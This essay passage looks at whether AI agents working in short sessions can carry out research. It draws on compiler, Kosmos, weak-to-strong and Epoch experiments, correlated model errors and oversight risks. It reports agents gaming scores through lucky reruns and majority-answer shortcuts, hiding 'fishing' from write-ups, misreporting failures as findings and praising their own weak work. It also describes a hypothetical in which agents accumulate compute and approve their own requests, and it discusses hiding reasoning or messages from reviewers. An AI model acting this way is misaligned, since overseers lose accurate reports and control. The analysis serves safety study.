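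Each session began in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier ones. The agent read the project's notes, chose a task and claimed it by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If another agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made it choose something else. When the agent finished, it merged its code with the other agents' and deleted the file, and a new session began. The agents had no manager and no other way to send each other messages. They mostly picked whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

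Carlini found that agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially once the project was large. They read about 14 times as much text as they wrote, though that count includes everything they saw, not just the notes. To make catching up easier, Carlini told the agents to update their progress files often, and had the tests print only a few lines and write the details to a log. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so by default they ran only a small random sample of them.

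The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the game Doom, as well as Linux for three kinds of processor. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that could pass the test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

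Carlini got the agents unstuck by using GCC, a standard compiler that already worked. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, those few files were fine. If it failed, the program recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the faulty files. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some failures appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and the agents needed another technique to find those pairs.

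The agents did the programming, but a person saw why they were stuck and found a way to split the work. Carlini had also chosen the goal and some of the design, and worked mostly on tests and feedback. When new features started to break old ones near the end, Carlini added stricter checks. No agent kept track of the whole project, although one had the job of criticising the overall design and another merged duplicate code from different sessions.

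The compiler's output is less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all turned off. Its version of one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs is over 60 kilobytes, but the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but didn't fully succeed, because repairs kept breaking something else.

Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. That is impressive for $20,000, but people have been writing C compilers for decades. The agents could also use GCC to get the right answer to almost any question they had, and a researcher studying something new has no such reference.

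### Kosmos: two hundred runs and one record

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, is closer to ordinary research. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question, and it works for up to 12 hours. It joins about 200 separate agent runs (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025).

Kosmos works in cycles. In each one, it assigns agents up to ten tasks, each a data analysis or a literature search. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses that record to propose the next tasks. When it judges the question answered, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to a paper or a piece of code. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches covering about 1,500 papers.

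If 20 cycles fill the 12 hours, each cycle lasts 36 minutes, so the separate runs are probably about as short as the human contributions in this comparison. No single agent has to remember the project, because the component that plans the next cycle can read the record.

Kosmos had no automatic checker for its conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test each one through their own analysis or reading, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 79 percent of the statements overall. They supported 86 percent of those based on data analysis and 82 percent of those based on the literature, but only 58 percent of those that interpreted the two together.

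That last figure is 11 statements out of 19, a small sample, and people misinterpret results too. Still, the weakest part was combining results across runs, which no single run could do. A reader who trusted the conclusions because the individual analyses were sound would have been wrong about two times in five.

Researchers had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. In one run, they gave Kosmos unpublished measurements of the chemicals in those brains. Kosmos identified the same main change as the researchers, which was in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates of the size of the changes were almost identical to theirs, and like them, it concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides.

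Kosmos then tried to rule out that the cells were also making new nucleotides. It found no link between the amounts of finished nucleotides and of their raw materials, and concluded that recycling was the explanation. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and showing how fast cells make something requires measurements over time. Even if the calculation was correct, this dataset couldn't settle the question, so Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion can't be considered definitive.

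They report seven discoveries in all, of which three reproduced existing findings and four were new. Academic groups working with the company estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own research. Mitchener and colleagues also calculated a figure from the amount of work, allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. For an average run, that gives

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months,

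where 174 is the number of working hours in a month. This measures how long a person would take to do the same tasks, but a good scientist might have skipped many of them.

The groups also judged the results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. They reported more valuable findings as the run went on, so the system kept making progress. However, going from 5 to 20 cycles only about doubled the estimated months of research.

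### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic has also tested automated research on weak-to-strong supervision, an alignment problem in which a less capable model has to teach a more capable one. People may one day face the same problem when they supervise AIs that know more than they do. The goal is for the more capable model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a score called performance gap recovered. It is

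(student − teacher) / (best − teacher),

where "best" is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the best possible student gets 80 and the actual student gets 75, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies shared findings on a forum and uploaded code for each other to use, and a program outside their workspaces scored every attempt.

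Each agent worked for about 89 hours on average, so this was not a short-session system. Like the compiler project, it had a shared record and an automatic checker, but its agents could pursue one line of research for days, which makes it a useful contrast.

The agents still benefited from direction. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting idea, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score than a team of nine without assigned ideas. The unassigned agents soon converged on a few approaches. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had seen the same shortage of variety in chains, and the shared forum may have made it worse, because agents could read what was already working.

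The agents benefited from people choosing their starting points, but often not from people choosing their steps. In early tests, workflows designed by people often constrained the agents unnecessarily and made their results worse. Wen and colleagues let the agents decide when to run an experiment, analyse data or train a model.

The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without any teaching. On programming questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct. They reran methods with different random numbers and picked the lucky runs. Limiting attempts stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

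Even legitimate improvements didn't always carry over to other tasks and models. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another carried over only to mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

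Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception. This extends the approach to other problems that come with a score, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and notice when a score stops measuring what it should.

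### Who did the coordinating

People chose the question in all three projects. They shared the coordinator's other jobs with the AI systems in different ways.

| Job | C compiler | Kosmos | Weak-to-strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the work | Agents chose tasks, but a person had to make the Linux kernel divisible | The system proposed tasks in each cycle | Researchers assigned starting ideas, and agents did the rest |
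| Keeping the record | Agents updated notes and code | The system updated its world model | Agents posted findings and code |
| Joining the pieces | Agents merged their own changes | The system wrote the reports | Agents built on each other's findings |
| Checking | Tests that a person found or wrote | Scientists, after the run | An automatic score, with researchers looking for cheating |
| Redirecting | A person changed the tests and assigned special roles | The system, between cycles | Agents, using their scores |

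Agents kept the record in all three projects, a job that took up much of the coordinators' time in Polymath and the relay. People did the most where success was hard to define or the agents had got stuck. Kosmos had the least human help during a run, but scientists then had to check which of its conclusions were true.

Counting interventions can also be misleading. Carlini's agents ran unattended, but they depended on tests that took a person a lot of work to prepare. The $20,000 price doesn't include that work.

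### Picking out what matters

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested whether six models could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models could use tools and had to gather the context they needed. Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

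Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

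In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the next session had received only the summary, it would have started from a false finding with no sign of the error.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

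A coordinator has to catch faulty results and turn ideas into workable experiments as part of checking and redirecting the work. Epoch didn't break the work into short sessions, so handovers can't explain the failures. A system with such a model as its coordinator could therefore go wrong even with perfect notes. The scores may not help much in predicting how soon this will change, since the requirements the models failed may be harder than the ones they met. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

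Epoch got a similar result when it tested models on a complete research project. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none.

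Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 called this fishing in its working notes but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it. In a relay of AI sessions, the next agent would need to see the notes and the failed runs as well as the polished report.

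Anthropic saw the same generosity when it had Claude build whole applications. Agents confidently praised their own plainly mediocre work. A separate Claude that only tested the application was better, but at first it too would find a real problem, talk itself into dismissing it and approve the work. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements became reasonable. Making a separate tester sceptical was still easier than making the builder criticise itself.

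### Short sessions or one long one

The same application project provides some evidence on whether restarting helps or hurts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up a job too early when it estimated that it was nearing the limit of its context window. Anthropic tried two remedies. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, so the same agent can continue. A reset starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handover note.

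Compaction, in which the model carries on from a summary, wasn't enough on its own for Sonnet 4.5. Resets, in which the model starts afresh with good notes, worked better and became essential, even though they added delay, cost and complexity.

Opus 4.5 mostly no longer stopped work too early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". With the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped having the model build one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours on a program for composing music, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

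They kept the planning agent, because without it the builder attempted too little. They also kept the tester, which found that users couldn't move clips of music around and that the record button didn't work. So with a more capable model, the building work needed to be divided less, but it still benefited from having separate agents plan and check it.

An earlier comparison by Anthropic used the same model, Opus 4.5, for a single agent and for a team with a planner, a builder and a tester. Both started from a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The team produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. But the team also had a much more detailed plan and repeated rounds of testing, so the comparison can't show whether the division of work, the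 plan or the testing made the difference.

None of these comparisons varied session length while keeping the model, task and budget the same. The switch from Sonnet to Opus changed the model as well as the resets. Kosmos's results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles show the effect of doing more work, not of doing the same work in shorter sessions. A better experiment would give three groups of agents the same research problem and budget. The first would work in one continuous session, the second would restart every half hour with full notes, and the third would restart just as often with notes on only its own part of the problem. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of restarting, and comparing the last two would show the effect of limiting the notes.

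The content of the notes may matter as much as how often the agent restarts. A summary discards information before anyone knows what later work will need, and Ought's players risked the same loss when they tidied their documents. Anthropic's newer system therefore keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the model can reread any part of it. The agent loses less information when it restarts, though the log won't help if nothing prompts the agent to look for what it needs.

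Anthropic introduced the resets to make its agents more effective, not safer, and removed them once a newer model no longer needed them.

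## Whether evidence about people carries over to AI

Most of the human projects needed someone to follow the whole effort, and Ought's relay, which had no such person, mostly failed. But an AI differs from a volunteer in several ways, some of which should make research in short episodes easier and some harder.

### Copies without office politics

John Wentworth, who read the relay as a clear failure, thinks its result was predictable. He was criticising a version of Christiano's scheme in which a question goes to an AI that imitates a person. The AI has little time, but it can pass smaller questions to copies of itself, which can do the same, forming an enormous tree. Wentworth calls this an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to have the faults of a real one, because the units at every level think like people.

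Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows how to write one, but he expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two together. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could also program. Companies would gain a lot from a general solution to this problem, and he thinks they still don't have one.

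Others objected that companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But solving alignment entirely in small pieces only works if every essential part of it can be split.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that human institutions have trouble because their members want different things, a problem that copies of one agent need not have. In an office, for example, everyone has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Economists' theories of why firms exist, and why markets waste effort, assume these differences. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the theories, and it becomes hard to explain why large firms exist. Dai was also sceptical of the tree of copies, but thought Wentworth was too confident in arguing from offices.

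Wentworth answered that assigning credit is hard even when nobody cheats, because somebody has to work out which contribution made the result good or bad. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a group house whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They trusted each other completely, but nobody could easily tell how much a given walk or takeaway mattered to someone else. They avoided a lot of arguing by charging themselves a dollar for each small unit of infection risk, because what people were willing to pay showed how much an activity mattered to them.

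Dai accepted the point about information but thought it mattered less when labour is almost free. If working out who needs what takes a thousand hours, a tree of AIs can spend that long on it.

But more copies also produce more mistakes, and Wentworth worried that persuasive ones would spread. Suppose an agent far down the tree ignores its question and instead sends up a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The agent above is convinced and passes it on. If each agent asks two questions and the tree is 20 levels deep, it has about a million agents at the bottom. If one in a thousand of them produces an argument like this, about a thousand such arguments start up the tree, and the most persuasive ones get furthest, whether or not they are true. This can happen without any agent being dishonest. Wentworth was more hopeful about systems that could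 run experiments, since an experiment can stop a persuasive error that would have spread through discussion.

Rohin Shah, who had predicted the relay's difficulties, pointed out another difference. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but developers who use one model throughout have to work out a procedure only once, so the procedure can be much more elaborate. Wentworth accepted this. The compiler project's sessions, for instance, could all start with the same instructions about notes.

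Neither side had much evidence about AI systems at the time. The compiler project now provides a little evidence for Wentworth's side, because its 16 agents had no careers to protect and still overwrote each other's fixes to the same bug.

Dai's argument also depends on the copies sharing a goal, and short-horizon training may prevent that. An AI that cares only about its reward in the current episode has no reason to help the copy that works in the next one. It might leave careless notes, or hide a failed test that would lower its score. Some agents in Krueger's experiment treated the next day's agent this way. Developers can reward good handovers, but then someone has to judge the notes as well as the work.

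### How much fits into an episode

An AI can do far more in a ten-minute session than a person can in ten minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write working code at the first attempt.

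A relay player who needed nine minutes to read the notes had one minute left to contribute. An AI that reads and works five times as fast can do 50 minutes of human work in the same ten-minute session, and reading the notes takes less than a fifth of it. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since the compiler agents still spent a lot of time getting oriented. But because AI reads faster and can do more work in each episode, the relay is too pessimistic as a guide to AI. Shah had thought that half-hour turns would make a relay much more promising, even on somewhat harder problems.

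As AI systems handle longer tasks, people also have to split up less work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If an AI can finish such a task in one episode, nobody has to find a way to divide it.

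It is less certain how much real research fits into an episode. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed three quarters of complex coding tasks in one area. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that companies found in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work has vaguer goals than a benchmark, so a developer who planned episodes around benchmark results could make the episodes far too ambitious.

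Fitting more work into an episode has both benefits and drawbacks for safety. If one session contains work that would take a person several days, training on it rewards planning over several days' worth of steps, even if the session lasts only an afternoon.

### A well-read newcomer

Regular contributors to Polymath, Foldit and Galaxy Zoo relied on memories of earlier sessions. An AI in a fresh episode has no such memories, so it could do less in the same position than the success of these projects suggests.

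The AI starts with broad general knowledge, including a working knowledge of number theory and Lean, but it doesn't know the project's history. METR compares its test conditions to those of a new employee or freelancer, because the skilled professionals whose times it uses as the human baseline had never seen the tasks before. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can replace eight hours of work by somebody who already knows the project.

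Good notes can supply only some of this history. An engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's essay recalled that colleagues on complex projects had to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't have thought of that or known to ask about it.

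A direct test would be to give AI agents the code, drafts and meeting notes of a half-finished research project and compare how well they and human researchers continue it. A group at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed this experiment. It would resemble Ought's relay, but would use a real project instead of puzzles and include a proper comparison group.

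### Thirty copies with the same mistake

Developers can run an AI episode many times and keep the best result, which would be hard to arrange with people. This is most useful with an automatic checker. METR found that GPT-5, now an old model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results. It also costs money. Udinmwen reports that AI agents can cost up to $23,000 a day for a single heavy user at OpenAI.

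Without a checker, the usual approach is to combine the answers, and this works much less well with copies of one model than with people. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much is lost. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and split the error of each answer into parts:

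error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, c is the further error that all its copies share on a particular question, and u is the error of one copy alone. Averaging N answers gives an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N,

where A is the variance of the shared errors and B the variance of the individual ones. Adding copies shrinks only the last term. In the typical model, the shared errors made up about 91 percent of the variance, so 30 copies were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If the copies had erred independently and in no particular direction, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

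Letting the copies discuss the questions didn't help. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93 percent, but the shared error had barely changed. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason.

These models were fairly small and couldn't look up the answers, so the exact figures may not apply to leading research agents. But stronger models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A crowd of AIs therefore probably shares many more biases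 than Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did.

Using different models is only a partial remedy. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used only one of the models, but no mixture beat the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 got the same 3 percent or so of questions wrong, much more than the average correlation between pairs would suggest.

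A test of AI models on Colombian law shows how much a group's performance depends on having a way to check answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so a reliable checker, like Lean in the Equational Theories Project, would have made the group better than any member. Without such a checker, running many copies gives AI much less of an advantage over a human crowd than one would expect from the number of copies.

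### Ten papers and one assumption

Shared errors are especially dangerous when researchers have to decide whether a new AI is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, the Security Institute group that proposed the continuation experiment examines a plan in which AIs research the safety of their successors (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). At each stage, somebody has to combine the findings into one estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. The group argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming and every individual paper is sound.

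Suppose AIs write ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory has a 20 percent chance of being false, and all ten papers would be misleading if it were, the probability that they all mislead is at least 20 percent. Treating the papers as independent would then make the combined estimate far too confident, even if the uncertainty given in each paper were correct.

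Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique. Bowkis and colleagues point out that others may be visible only across a whole group of papers and not in any pair, or may appear suddenly when a new model gains an ability that earlier work had ruled out. An agent that spends one episode on one paper is unlikely to notice connections that span many papers. An overseer could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

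They class this as a task that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Steering a body of research is another such task, because it means deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. People can't reliably train an AI to do these tasks by approving the answers they think are good, because the training would also reward mistakes that people tend to miss.

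Human research has these problems too. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory showed that it didn't exist. Bowkis and colleagues think errors in AI research will be harder to catch, partly because training selects for work that looks right to reviewers. AIs also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And in alignment, researchers might discover an error only by releasing a dangerous AI.

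Splitting the judgement into smaller questions doesn't fully solve this. Some of those questions still have no clear answer, such as how much can be learned about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. The answers then have to be combined. Existing methods mostly combine them as steps in a logical argument, but a safety estimate needs a way to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

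This argument about future research programmes is not based on measurements, and nobody knows how large the errors would be. But current results give little reason to hand these jobs to AIs yet. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

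Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to keep the human share of the work manageable. An AI would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. The summary would be judged by how accurate those predictions were. A person could then read a few papers instead of hundreds, although a mistake repeated throughout the original research would also appear in the summary.

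### How the long horizon can return

Whoever combines the evidence and steers the research has to consider the whole project. If an AI does this for months and its developers reward it for how the project turns out, its training favours the long-range planning that short episodes are supposed to avoid.

Restarting the coordinator every hour doesn't necessarily help, because a plan can survive in the shared record. Suppose one agent writes in the record that the project will need more computing power by March and that the next session should request it. The next agent makes the request, because the record lists it as a task and finishing tasks earns reward. A later agent finds that waiting for approval has slowed the work, so it proposes that the system approve its own requests. None of these agents cares about anything beyond its own session, but over several months the system gains resources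 and independence.

Ordinary research projects also carry plans forward this way, and this is usually fine. The danger depends largely on who judges the steps. If a person rewards each step only when it seems wise in itself, as in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, the agents have no reason to pursue anything the person wouldn't approve. If developers instead reward every session for the project's final success, a session can earn reward by setting up a later one, so training again covers the whole project.

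Carlsmith discusses a related warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that an AI which only makes plans is one line of code away from being dangerous. That line would create a loop in which a computer carries out each plan and asks for the next one. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a tool someone could misuse is different from a tool with dangerous goals of its own. The distinction is fair, but an automated research system needs a similar loop to be useful, so developers would build one on purpose. They would also be tempted to remove the person who approves each step, because that person is the slowest part of the process.

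### What people can learn from the record

The main reply is that people can read the record, which was one of Stuhlmüller's reasons for keeping contributions short. A reviewer who finds a suspicious plan can delete it and start the next session without it. The reviewer could also give one copy of the model the full notes and another an edited version, then compare what the two copies do. It is much harder to remove a plan from a model that has been running continuously, or a habit that training has built into it.

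But a person has to recognise the plan as a problem. The request for computing power in the example would look like sensible project management, and the proposal to speed up approvals might too. A large project also produces far more text than anyone can read carefully, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to be under pressure to check it quickly. If reviewers have another AI read the notes, it may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote them.

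The notes may also leave out much of the reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without writing down any intermediate steps, the model could probably solve problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. So an AI could now think through something as demanding as several relay turns and record only its conclusion.

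An unwritten plan would normally be lost when the episode ended, but the next episode runs the same model, which might reach the same conclusion again from the same facts, just as 30 copies make the same mistake without consulting each other. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for most readers. Bowkis and colleagues mention this as a way a model could tell that it is being tested. Another copy might also learn more from a note than a human reviewer can see in it.

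Developers could restrict the notes to short entries in a standard form, which would be easier to check and leave less room for hidden messages. But the next session would then have less information about why earlier attempts had failed, which a coordinator needs to redirect the work.
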